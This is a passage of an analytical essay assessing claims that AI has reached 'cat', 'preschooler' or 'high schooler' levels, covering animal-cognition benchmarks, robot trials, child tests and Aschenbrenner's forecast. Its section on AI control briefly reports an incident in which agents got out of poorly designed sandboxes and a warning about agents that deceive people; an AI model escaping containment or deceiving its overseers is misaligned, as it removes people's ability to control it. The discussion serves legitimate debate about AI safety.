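*The Animal-AI Olympics* (2019), by Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret and Marta Halina, described a competition that tested AI systems by making them act rather than answer questions. An AI controls a simple creature that has to find food in a simulated arena. Psychologists have given animals similar tasks for a century. For example, the creature may have to move away from food it can see to get around a transparent barrier, or remember that food is behind a wall after it rolls out of sight. Competitors knew what kinds of object could appear but not the tests themselves, so they could not train their programs on the answers. The winning program failed more than half of the tests.

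*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the competition's programs on a selection of the tests. Children and programs did about equally well at simple navigation, and both did badly at using tools. The children did far better at detours, at working out where food must be by ruling out other places, and at keeping track of hidden food. This is one of the few fair comparisons that gave children and machines the same tasks in the same arena, and even here the results varied by ability.

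In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf and colleagues (2024) also gave the tests to leading LLMs of the time, showing them pictures of the arena and letting them write simple commands for moving and turning. The models could do some of the tasks without any special training, but children did better. This is useful evidence about the models of 2024, which LeCun was talking about when he first compared LLMs with cats. It is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which do far better on the games of ARC-AGI-3, where a player also has to work things out by acting.

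The tests also don't include cats, because cats can't operate a video game. Researchers instead compare AI in a simulated arena with animals in real laboratories, so a difference in scores may come from the setting. For example, the AI has a narrow view and no sense of touch, but it never has to keep its balance.

*Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023), whose many authors include LeCun, proposes a more ambitious test. Its "embodied Turing test" adapts Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, by requiring a simulated or robotic animal to behave like the real one. The paper suggests testing an artificial beaver on building a dam and an artificial squirrel on jumping through trees. This has a big advantage over "cat-level" as people normally use it, because each species gets tasks that suit it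 and nobody has to rank the species. To succeed, the artificial animal would also have to deal with new situations as flexibly as the real one does.

No machine has come close to passing this test. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind built one of the more impressive partial attempts, a simulated rat whose neural network learned to copy the recorded movements of real rats. It moves convincingly, but it does not decide to look for food.

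### Robots in 2026

LeCun told the BBC in the summer of 2026 that LLMs were "largely hopeless for robotics". That November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested the claim fairly directly in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. "Largely hopeless" is too strong for a model that mostly succeeds, particularly as OpenAI did not build it for robots. But it still failed 39 times, in a simulation, and a cat has to be much more reliable than that in its everyday movements to survive.

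*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, also from November, reports a Google DeepMind trial in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time. This is better evidence than a simulation that AI can now control hands and arms well enough to be useful, but the trial covered only one job in one kind of place. If the 96% rate applies to each part, a robot that handles a thousand parts in a shift will fail with about forty of them, which is too many for it to work unsupervised.

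A factory trial and a comparison with a cat test almost opposite abilities. In the factory, the robot repeats one task with objects that people have chosen and put in known places. A cat can do nothing useful on a production line, but within a few days of arriving in an unfamiliar house, it will know where the food and the warm spots are, which door leads outside and which furniture will take its weight. Scoring 100% in the factory would not by itself bring the robot any closer to doing this, so the missing four percentage points don't measure how far it is from matching a cat.

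LeCun's own approach has produced some early results with robots. *AMI not AGI?* quotes a summary of V-JEPA 2, a system that learned from video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings, which is impressively little practice. It could pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories where it had never collected any data. Moving an object to match a picture is still a small part of what a cat does, so V-JEPA 2 shows that his method can work, but not that it is ahead of its rivals.

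LeCun is right about the 2026 version of the claim. No robot can do the range of things a cat does around a house, and none seems very close. He was partly wrong about the 2024 version at the time, and that version is clearly wrong now, because LLMs reason far better than any cat.

### Mouse, dog and six-year-old

Rodney Brooks, who argued for building animal-like machines first, also put dates on animal levels. Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba and has long complained that people expect too much of robots too soon. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions and promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95. Three of them are level comparisons:

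- An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse will not arrive before 2030.
- A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog will not arrive before 2048.
- A robot that understands its own existence, or that of people, as a six-year-old does will not arrive before 2050.

Moravec had expected mouse-level robots by about 2020 and human-level ones by 2040. The mouse-level forecast failed when the year passed without such a robot. Brooks's dates are later, and each is the earliest at which he thinks something could happen, so only an early arrival can prove him wrong. Nothing has contradicted his three predictions so far, but the same would be true of a prediction that no robot will be as faithful as a dog before 2030. His record so far is therefore weak evidence for the particular years he chose.

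Brooks's prediction about the mouse deserves the most attention. By an ongoing existence, he means that no day repeats another, whereas he thought every day was a repeat for the AI systems of 2018. What happens to a mouse one day changes what it does the next. This is close to the lasting memory on LeCun's list, and a language model that keeps notes while working for weeks on one project arguably has some of it already. If someone says in 2029 that such a system has reached the level of a mouse, people will disagree about whether Brooks meant a mouse's memory or its whole way of life, because the prediction doesn't specify which.

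In his January 2026 review, Brooks added forecasts for the next ten years, including that robots' hands will remain pathetic compared with human ones beyond 2036. This is a better prediction than one that compares AI to an animal, because anyone can check it by giving a robot a set of keys, a shirt button and a ripe tomato to handle.

### Must control wait for the cat?

In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote that the world urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. LeCun replied that people should first have at least a faint idea of how to build something cleverer than a cat (both quoted in Simple Model's *AI Boom's Best-Credentialed Skeptic*). Even if he is right that no such design exists, the work can wait only if an AI can't become dangerously hard to control before it has a cat's abilities, and if there will still be enough time to prepare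 once a cat-level design appears.

The first assumption, that an AI must match a cat before it can be dangerous, depends on ranking all minds on a single scale. But an AI might become hard to control because it can write computer code, find security flaws and persuade people, even if it can't do physical things a cat can, such as jumping onto a shelf. In a debate that The Decoder reported, LeCun said that LLMs posed no existential threat because they couldn't really plan. His opponent Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, warned of agents that develop goals of their own and deceive people.

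LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. He said the agents did what people had asked of them, and the sandboxes, the closed-off environments that should have contained them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the cause, but a badly designed sandbox matters only if the system inside can get out. The attack shows that controlling AI became a practical problem before anyone had built a system as intelligent as a cat, though it doesn't show that LLMs could threaten humanity, which is the scale of threat LeCun was talking about.

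The assumption about time is just as doubtful. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI could easily take decades, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. In April 2026 he said that within five years we might at best be convinced that we were on a good path to it. Those estimates of when human-level AI will arrive may be right, but his argument depends on how long it will take to get from a cat to a human. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the situation to an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years. Nobody would wait until it was close to start work, because nobody knows how long the work will take.

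The best argument for taking animal levels seriously is also a reason not to put off safety work until AI reaches the level of a cat. If evolution's timetable is a guide, reaching animal-level intelligence is nearly all of the work of reaching human-level intelligence. Zador, Escola and colleagues, in a paper LeCun co-authored, similarly expect that building machines with the perception and movement of animals would be most of the work, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller. If they are right, a cat-level machine would give very late warning of human-level AI.

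LeCun has a better argument that doesn't depend on the comparison with cats. He thinks we can't make a machine safe before we know how it works, and has compared today's calls for regulation to regulating aviation before anyone had built a modern aeroplane. He wants future systems to be designed with fixed goals and guardrails, which would make much of today's work on controlling LLMs irrelevant. If he is right that LLMs are a dead end, this is a serious objection to that work. But LLMs have done several things he said they never would, so it would be rash to rely entirely on his being right about this.

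In 2024, Hassabis also thought AI was less intelligent than a cat. A year earlier, he had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

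## Does passing a child's test show a child's ability?

Brooks had compared robots with children long before he forecast mouse-level and dog-level AI. In about 2005 he hoped to build a machine with the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and a toddler's skill at recognising objects, according to Spinney, in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*. He later added two more goals, and in 2018 Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV*, described all four. An AI should be able to:

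- recognise objects as well as a two-year-old
- understand spoken language as well as a four-year-old
- use its hands as skilfully as a six-year-old
- understand other people as well as an eight-year-old

Each goal names a skill, so none of them requires a single ranking of minds.

### Performance and competence

Brooks wanted well-informed people to judge an AI against these goals by spending a long time with it and with children of the right age, not by giving it the tests that psychologists give children. He reasoned that performance, meaning how well someone does a particular task, differs from competence, the general ability that we assume lies behind it. In a 2017 essay, he imagined a program that correctly labels a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park. A person who could do that would also know roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether it is good to eat, but the image-labelling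 programs of the time had no such knowledge.

We often infer people's competence from their performance, and we are usually right, because nearly everyone who can name a frisbee also knows what it is for. The same inference about a machine may be right or wrong, depending on the machine. Today's LLMs can label a photograph of a frisbee and also answer questions about frisbees, so a critic can't assume that a machine that passes a test always lacks the broader ability.

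Any verdict on Brooks's four goals is partly a matter of opinion, although he called them "unambiguous levels of competence". Two well-informed people could live with the same robot for a month and still disagree about whether it understood others as well as an eight-year-old does.

At one of his talks, Brooks held up a key that a two-year-old in the audience had never seen before and asked her what it was. She told him it was a key. Children of her age can also recognise a very oddly shaped chair, or see that a rock would do as a seat. Leading LLMs that accept images can usually do these things too. But Brooks added that a two-year-old who sees one drawing of a giraffe will recognise giraffes for life, whether in photographs, as toys or at the zoo. An LLM can often match a new object to a single picture while it has the picture available, but the connections in its network don't change afterwards.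 Whether AI has met this goal depends partly on whether saved notes and pictures count as learning.

The four-year-old Brooks described can follow a conversation among several people, work out from gaze and tone of voice who a remark is for, and cope with strong accents and half-finished sentences. Voice assistants now handle some of this with one speaker, but a noisy family dinner would be much harder. LLMs overtook four-year-olds at written language years ago, though most four-year-olds can't read, and success in a text chat is poor evidence that a machine could follow the conversation at that dinner.

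The six-year-old can tie shoelaces, eat with chopsticks and safely pick up a cat. This is the goal AI has most clearly failed to meet, since robots in 2026 are reliable only at a few narrow jobs. The eight-year-old's social understanding is the most disputed of the four goals, because LLMs have done well on a famous test of one part of it. An older experiment shows that such a result may mean little.

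### A four-year-old's IQ

In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015), Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues gave the verbal part of a standard IQ test for young children to ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday facts that volunteers contributed over the web. ConceptNet stores each fact as two ideas and a relation between them, such as "penguin", "at location", "zoo". It couldn't process the questions in the form a child hears them, so the researchers wrote short programs to turn each question into a list of concepts. Ohlsson, a psychologist, marked the answers.

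IQ scores depend on the test-taker's age, so the researchers had to assign ConceptNet hypothetical ages. Scored as a four-year-old, it had a verbal IQ of 100, which is average, so its mental age was about four. Its verbal IQ was 88 when scored as a five-year-old and 72 when scored as a seven-year-old.

The result was an average of very uneven scores. The test has five verbal parts, each with an average score of 10 for children of a given age, and about two-thirds of children score between 7 and 13. Scored as a four-year-old, ConceptNet got 13 for defining words and 13 for finding what two things have in common. It got 10 for general information, but only 7 for identifying things from clues and 7 for explaining everyday matters, such as why people shake hands. An examiner needs only three of the five parts and can choose some of them. ConceptNet was at the 79th percentile of four-year-olds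 on its three best parts and the 21st on its three worst.

ConceptNet's mistakes were also unlike a child's. The real test questions are secret, so the researchers illustrated the mistakes with similar questions of their own. ConceptNet's best explanation of why we put on sunscreen in summer was "used for box". Another question described an animal that has a mane if it is male, lives in Africa and is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat.

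Many four-year-olds might not think of "lion", but few would answer "farm". The test works for children because their abilities develop together. A child who can define as many words as the average four-year-old has almost certainly learned that a farm is not an animal, so the examiner doesn't need to check. ConceptNet could supply definitions without that knowledge, because volunteers had typed the definitions in.

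Ohlsson and colleagues denied that ConceptNet had a four-year-old's verbal abilities. They recommended the test as a way to compare AI systems and find their weaknesses, which requires no claim about age. They also mention a 1960s program, written to solve picture analogies, that did about as well on those from an IQ test as pupils in the ninth to twelfth grades. Taken at face value, the two scores would mean that AI had declined from a high-school level to a preschool level in fifty years.

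### Where will she look for the elephant?

Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. In the version Brooks describes, a woman sees a toy elephant in box A and leaves the room. The experimenter moves the elephant to box B while the child watches, then asks where the woman will look when she comes back. The right answer is box A. Most children answer correctly by about age five, so a machine that passed convincingly would still be well short of Brooks's eight-year-old, who can also explain what other people want and why.

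In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that a version of GPT-3 released in November 2022 solved 93% of such tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds do. He gave the model each story as text and had it complete sentences about what the person in the story believed.

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, soon replied by changing small details of the stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so Sam should believe it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model still answered that Sam believed it contained chocolate. It made a similar mistake when Sam couldn't read the label. Ullman argued that such mistakes should count for more than a high average score, because someone who understood beliefs would not make them.

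Kosinski then made the test much stricter. In the version he published in 2024, each of 40 tasks had eight variants, including some in which the person's belief was true. A model had to get all eight right to earn a point. The model that had scored 93% now scored 20%. GPT-4 scored 75%, which Kosinski likened to the performance of six-year-olds.

Much of the fall from 93% to 20% could come from requiring the model to get all eight variants right. A model that gets each variant right 82% of the time, independently of the others, will get all eight right only 0.82⁸, or 20%, of the time. The same model can look like a nine-year-old under one scoring rule and like a very young child under another. The children in the older studies did not have to pass eight variants for each point, so GPT-4's match with six-year-olds is only rough.

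Children can also fail when a test is changed slightly. In 2010 the psychologist William Fabricius and colleagues reported that many children who pass false-belief tasks fail similar ones in which the person's belief is true. Some psychologists think these children are using a shortcut, while others think the question confuses them because the answer is so obvious. If the children are using a shortcut, passing the standard task doesn't show that even a child fully understands belief.

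The written version is also easier than the original in one way, because the writer has already picked out the relevant facts and put them into sentences. A child in the room has to notice what the woman saw, remember that she left and ignore the elephant's real position. A model that answers the written version correctly may still be unable to pick out the relevant facts in a real room.

Psychologists have also used the task since the 1980s and described it in many papers and textbooks, so LLMs have seen worked examples of it. The models in these studies are long obsolete, and newer ones have probably seen Ullman's variants too, so they could get the same stories right simply because they have read about them. Watching what an AI assistant does when nobody is testing it would be more informative. Suppose a meeting moves to another room and one colleague misses the message. An assistant that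 tells her without being asked is keeping track of what she believes and acting on it.

### A picture test for children and models

Most of these difficulties come from putting a child's test into words. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, tried to avoid them with 388 picture puzzles that need very little language. The puzzles include finding the odd one out among nearly identical shapes, following one line through a tangle, counting both the visible and hidden blocks in a stack, and continuing a pattern. The researchers chose the types of puzzle from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development.

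Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1% on the whole set. The best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. Both models often lost track of a line where it crossed another. In one puzzle, Gemini had to follow three lines from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins, and it swapped two of the bins.

Twenty children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from one school, took only a 20-question version of the test. Each group had 45 minutes. Most of the leading models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds.

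This is the fairest comparison of recent models with children described so far, but the ages are imprecise because a gap of 20 points on a 20-question test is only four questions. Chen and colleagues also write that three-year-olds can solve such tasks "effortlessly", which their own results contradict. Gemini scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, so it can't have scored much above 80%, and the three-year-olds scored lower still. Some of the puzzles are hard even for adults, who got only 78% when they had to work out how a cube unfolds.

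The best score then rose from about half to nearly the adult average in six months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published results for several leading models when it announced Kimi K3 (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 90.5% on the full set, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. A conclusion in January that LLMs could never learn to see like a child would have looked premature by July.

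But the July models could also write and run programs in Python. A model can use a program to enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or trace a line, whereas the people had only their eyes. Kimi gives no BabyVision scores without Python, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better vision. The source of the improvement doesn't matter to someone who only wants puzzles solved, but a program that follows a line by checking the colour of each pixel is no evidence that the model sees as a child does.

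Practice could also explain some of the rise. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 similar puzzles for training, and other developers could easily collect more. A child who had done a thousand of these puzzles would get better at them without necessarily getting better at finding a shoe under the bed.

A failed test can be just as hard to interpret. *ResVision* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Chinese model, Qwen 3.8, had to count objects in a row. It was nearly always right with six or eight objects, right about a quarter of the time with ten, and never right with twelve or more. An LLM converts a picture into a grid of numerical codes before reasoning about it. The researchers trained a simple program to read the number of objects from Qwen's codes, and the program was right every time. Choosing among seven possible numbers, as the program did, is easier than counting, but its success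 shows that the codes contained information that Qwen failed to use.

The same researchers found that resizing pictures to suit the model and showing close-ups next to the whole picture raised the average score of four models by 3.9 points across 29 benchmarks, without any retraining. A short-sighted child who takes a picture test without glasses may also do badly, but that wouldn't show that the child can't reason about pictures.

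Models can also score badly because they have to answer in words. A person solving a maze draws a line through it, while a chatbot usually has to describe the route. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted 280 of the puzzles for image generators, which could mark their answers on the picture. The best got only 18.3%, and none solved any of the mazes. These were different models and were scored differently, so the results aren't directly comparable, but being able to draw was clearly not enough to do well.

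The wording of the questions can also make a visual test too easy. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a model scored 42.9% on a college-level picture test without seeing the pictures. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model was getting many answers from the wording and from what it already knew. A high score on that test would therefore be poor evidence that a model can interpret pictures.

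### Childhood as a timetable

Some researchers have treated childhood as a route to human-level AI, in which each stage prepares for the next. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI with broad, human-like abilities, proposed an "AGI Preschool" with Stephan Bugaj in 2009. An AI would control a simulated or physical robot in a nursery school, where it would play with blocks, draw, listen to stories and get on with others. Goertzel expected the wide mix of activities to make general ability hard to fake. In 2012 he and eleven other researchers published a broader roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, whose milestones included preschool learning, school learning and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

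In a 2006 talk, Goertzel argued that AI might reach the point of rapidly improving itself within ten years if people really tried. Nobody funded the effort he had in mind, so 2016 was not a proper test of the forecast. LLMs have since learned to write essays and pass school exams without first learning to play with blocks, which counts against the idea that preschool is a necessary stage.

In 2018 DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced a programme called Machine Common Sense, which had two groups of researchers. One group built systems meant to learn from experience, as infants do, and to acquire abilities that appear in the first 18 months of life, such as knowing that hidden objects still exist and that people act for reasons. The tests for these systems came from infant research. Babies look longer at impossible events, such as a ball vanishing behind a screen, so a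 machine should also register such events as unexpected. The other group worked on systems that would learn common sense by reading the web and answer common-sense questions.

The reading route reached its target much sooner, mostly because of developers outside the programme. By March 2023, GPT-4 scored 95% on HellaSwag, a 2019 test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. People score about 96%. That same year, Gala Stojnić and colleagues reported that eleven-month-old babies expect a character in a simple animation to pursue a goal, and that the neural networks they tested did not make the same predictions.

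Machines have since made progress on the infant tests. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, tested V-JEPA, a model that learned from video by predicting missing parts. They showed it possible and impossible versions of the same events. On one set of videos, its predictions were further off for the impossible version 98% of the time, though it did much worse on two other sets. LLMs that accept video could discuss almost any subject, but they did little better than chance on these tests of things babies know before they can talk.

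For *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011), Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 experts at a 2009 conference on AGI when machines would reach certain milestones. These included solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged eight or nine), passing the Turing test and doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize. The respondents were probably more optimistic than most AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040, and expected third-grade ability somewhat earlier and Nobel-quality science somewhat later.

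The respondents disagreed a good deal about the order. One thought that outstanding science might be easier for a machine than imitating a human, because an imitator has to copy people's boredom and distraction, which science doesn't require.

The median date for passing the Turing test now looks about fifteen years too late. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked by text to a person and a machine for five minutes and then picked which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. Longer conversations with expert judges would be a harder test, but Turing also used five minutes in his own forecast.

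The median respondents got the order right, but their dates too late, if a third-grader's problems are only written schoolwork. GPT-4 could do most of that work in 2023, the Turing result came in 2025, and LLMs solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, which is arguably work of Nobel quality. But a third-grader also solves physical problems, like a stuck zip or a knotted shoelace. If those count, the order was wrong, because machines did the Nobel-quality work first.

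## Did the step from "preschooler" to "smart high schooler" predict what came next?

The experts in the 2009 survey estimated dates for school milestones that no machine had come near. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner gave school levels to existing language models and extended the series into the future. He had recently worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027. He thought millions of copies could then speed up AI research, and that vastly superhuman AI might follow in about a year.

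Kannegieter (2024) points out in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same idea. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make it wrong.

### From computing power to school years

The forecast has five steps:

1. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs).
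2. Over those four years, the models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high schooler.
3. Effective compute will grow by about 5 more OOMs by the end of 2027.
4. A similar increase will bring a similar jump in ability, from a smart high schooler to a PhD or other expert.
5. Developers will also turn chatbots into agents, so the models will be able to do an expert's job and not just answer an expert's questions.

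An OOM is a factor of ten. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of the growth in effective compute draws on data from Epoch AI, which put GPT-2's training at about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and GPT-4's at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 therefore took 2,000 to 10,000 times as many. Over a longer period, the computing power used to train the leading models grew by about half an OOM a year, or roughly tripled annually.

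Better algorithms contributed about as much. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given accuracy fell by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI's estimate for language models was similar but less certain, and the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods.

The two trends add up to one OOM a year. The end of 2027 is nearly five years after GPT-4's release, so Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs fits the trend. With that increase, a company that needed three months to train GPT-4 could train an equally good model in about a minute. But his range was 3 to 6 OOMs, and 3 OOMs would be only half to two-thirds of the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

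Aschenbrenner used the word "unhobbling" for removing a model's obvious handicaps, for example by letting it reason in writing before it answers or giving it a web browser. He called the gains from unhobbling the hardest to quantify, though he had some evidence that they were large. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had tested versions of GPT-4 on a set of tasks for agents. The bare model succeeded at 5% of them, the version OpenAI released at 20%, and a version with better post-training and tools at nearly 40%.

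Nobody had measured the step from preschooler to smart high schooler, or shown that another 5 orders of magnitude would produce an equally large step. The second claim treats school levels as an interval scale, but the essay gives no way to compare the distance from preschooler to high schooler with the distance from high schooler to expert.

### How GPT-2 became a preschooler

Aschenbrenner admitted that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". He mostly chose the labels by recalling what had impressed people about each model when it came out. GPT-2 could sometimes write a nearly coherent paragraph, which he said "would have been impressive for a preschooler". GPT-3 wrote simple poems and very basic code. He also had exam results for GPT-4, which did better than the vast majority of high schoolers on the SAT and Advanced Placement exams.

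The labels "preschooler" and "smart high schooler" don't come from a common test. One of the examples used to show off GPT-2 was a paragraph about the American Civil War, which no preschooler could write, yet the model could barely count to five, which many preschoolers can do. "Preschooler" is a compromise between these facts, and someone who gave more weight to counting would have chosen a younger age.

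GPT-4's level also depended on the test, and could be described as that of a graduate student, an excellent undergraduate or a ten-year-old who struggles with arithmetic. Before its release, it scored 42.5% on the MATH competition problems, slightly more than the computer science PhD student who had tried them. On a university midterm in the economist Bryan Caplan's class, it would have earned one of the top marks. Yet schoolchildren can multiply five-digit numbers on paper, and GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten of these multiplications right, according to Kannegieter.

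### One model, several ages

Four days after the essay came out, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke at Dartmouth College. Golec (2024), in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*, reports that she expected PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks in the coming years. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*, she compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high school student, and guessed that PhD level would take about a year and a half. In his August 2025 speech, Altman put both models at later stages of education than Murati had.

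The table turns each speaker's labels into a forecast, using assumed ages of 2 for a toddler, 8 for an elementary schooler, 16 for a high school student (17 if smart), 20 for a college student and 28 for a new PhD. None of the speakers made this calculation.

| Speaker | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | Years of growing up per calendar year | PhD level at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | Toddler | Smart high school student | 5.4 | Spring 2025 |
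| Aschenbrenner | Elementary schooler | Smart high schooler | 3.2 | Summer 2026 |
| Altman | High school student | College student | 1.4 | Autumn 2028 |

All three people were describing the same two models, but the dates are more than three years apart. Murati's and Altman's labels for GPT-3 differ by about 14 years of age, as much as the whole step from preschooler to smart high schooler. Any trend through these labels therefore depends mostly on who chose them.

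Altman's labels don't fit his own conclusion. At his pace, PhD level was still three years away, but he said in the same speech that GPT-5 had already reached it. He simply labeled each new main version of GPT with the next stage of education.

The speakers may have meant different things. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quotes Altman as saying that GPT-3 "sort of felt to me" like a high school student. That could accurately describe his impression even if GPT-3 failed tests that a ten-year-old would pass, but it doesn't belong on the same trend line as someone else's judgment of how well the models reason.

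Murati and Aschenbrenner did agree about GPT-4, but their agreement is weak evidence that the label was right, because they had recently worked at the same company and could easily have picked up the comparison there.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has used the same stages with different dates. In November 2024, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that models were starting to reach PhD level, after being at undergraduate level in 2023 and high school level in 2022. In July 2025, he said on the Big Technology Podcast (*AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*) that models had been like a smart high school student "a couple years ago", which would be about 2023, the year he had earlier given for undergraduate level.

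In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that models were "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff", and had gone beyond that in programming. Fifteen months earlier, he had said they were starting to reach that level. The models had improved a great deal since then, but his label for them had hardly changed. He was speaking loosely each time, and had warned in 2024 that people could quibble about which tasks he meant, which is a fair defence of the remarks but doesn't make them more useful as data.

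### Objections to the growing child

In August 2024, Kannegieter disputed the starting point, that GPT-4 was as smart as a bright high schooler. If it were, he argued, it would already be doing many more of the jobs that high schoolers can do. He pointed out that the models couldn't drive or multiply long numbers, and that they invented court cases and recommended putting glue in pizza sauce. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles from the same series as the games in ARC-AGI-3, the best AI score was 43%, against a human average of 84%.

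He was right that GPT-4's abilities did not match any high schooler's. But most of these failures did not predict what came next. In December 2024, less than five months after his article, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on ARC, and 88% when it used far more computing power. Models that can run code now multiply long numbers easily. Robotaxis drive on city streets, although they are separate systems built for driving.

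Invented facts have been harder to eliminate. Artificial Analysis found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. So one of the strongest models still has a fault that Kannegieter thought would rule out using AI as an independent researcher. Other developers' models guess much less often, which suggests that the fault is not inherent in the technology.

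Aschenbrenner had an answer to objections like Kannegieter's. He thought GPT-4 mostly had the raw intelligence of a smart high schooler already, and that its remaining failures were mainly due to hobbling. This makes the label very hard to test, because he can attribute any failure to hobbling instead of a lack of intelligence. The same reasoning would equally support calling GPT-4 a college student.

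The GPT series also differs from a growing child in how it improves. Aschenbrenner wrote that AI was developing at about three times the speed of a child, and that this child had just finished high school and would soon be taking the reader's job. A four-year-old becomes a high schooler by learning, but OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-4 separately, so the series keeps getting better only if engineers keep finding improvements.

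The ability to learn also matters for the end of the forecast, because Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to build up experience, much like a new researcher who gets better over months on the job. But when he called GPT-2 a preschooler, he compared what it could write with what a preschooler can do, and ignored how much better a preschooler is at learning.

Aschenbrenner's forecast begins at the end of high school, where he had to switch from a scale of ages to a scale of qualifications. Average test scores level off after the school years, so a mental age of 28 means very little. People don't get doctorates just by growing older, and most never get one. Even if AI had progressed at a steady pace from preschooler to high schooler, that would not show how long it needed to become a good researcher.

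### The forecast without the labels

Much of Aschenbrenner's forecast doesn't depend on the school labels. Developers had found that models reliably improved with each tenfold increase (OOM) in effective compute, and OpenAI had shown a consistent trend in scores on programming problems over a millionfold range of computing power. Another 5 OOMs would therefore probably bring large gains over GPT-4.

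He also made an argument about timing that didn't use the labels. Nobody knows how many OOMs are needed to build an AI that can do an AI researcher's job. He estimated that developers would add more than 10 in the 2020s, while chips alone used to improve by only 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade. He expected progress to slow sharply in the early 2030s, since spending and chip specialisation can't keep increasing so fast. If the required number is equally likely to be anywhere within a wide range, developers are much more likely to reach it in the 2020s than in a typical decade. This is a good reason to take short timelines seriously, but it supports "quite possibly this decade" better than 2027.

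Aschenbrenner's forecast was most specific about unhobbling. He estimated that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a forty-hour week. GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of thought. He suggested that a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their own mistakes, letting them work on a problem for the equivalent of weeks or months. Three months after the essay, OpenAI released o1, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning.

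Without the labels, the forecast has nothing to link better scores to the ability to do a job. A trend in test scores can suggest that a model will soon answer 90% of a set of questions, but not whether that model can run a research project. The labels appeared to settle this, because readers know that someone with a PhD can do research. I think the labels did the most harm here, because they made the least certain step sound obvious.

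### How the forecast stands in December 2026

| What Aschenbrenner forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Models match experts on GPQA within a generation or two | Right |
| Developers get past the shortage of training text | Right so far |
| Models "outpace college graduates" by 2025 or 2026 | Right for exams and many short office tasks, too vague otherwise |
| Models reason at length, use computers and work as agents by 2027 | Right, although they are less reliable than a good colleague |
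| Models can do all of an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Not yet, with a year left |
| Models can do nearly all remote jobs by 2027 | Not yet, with a year left |
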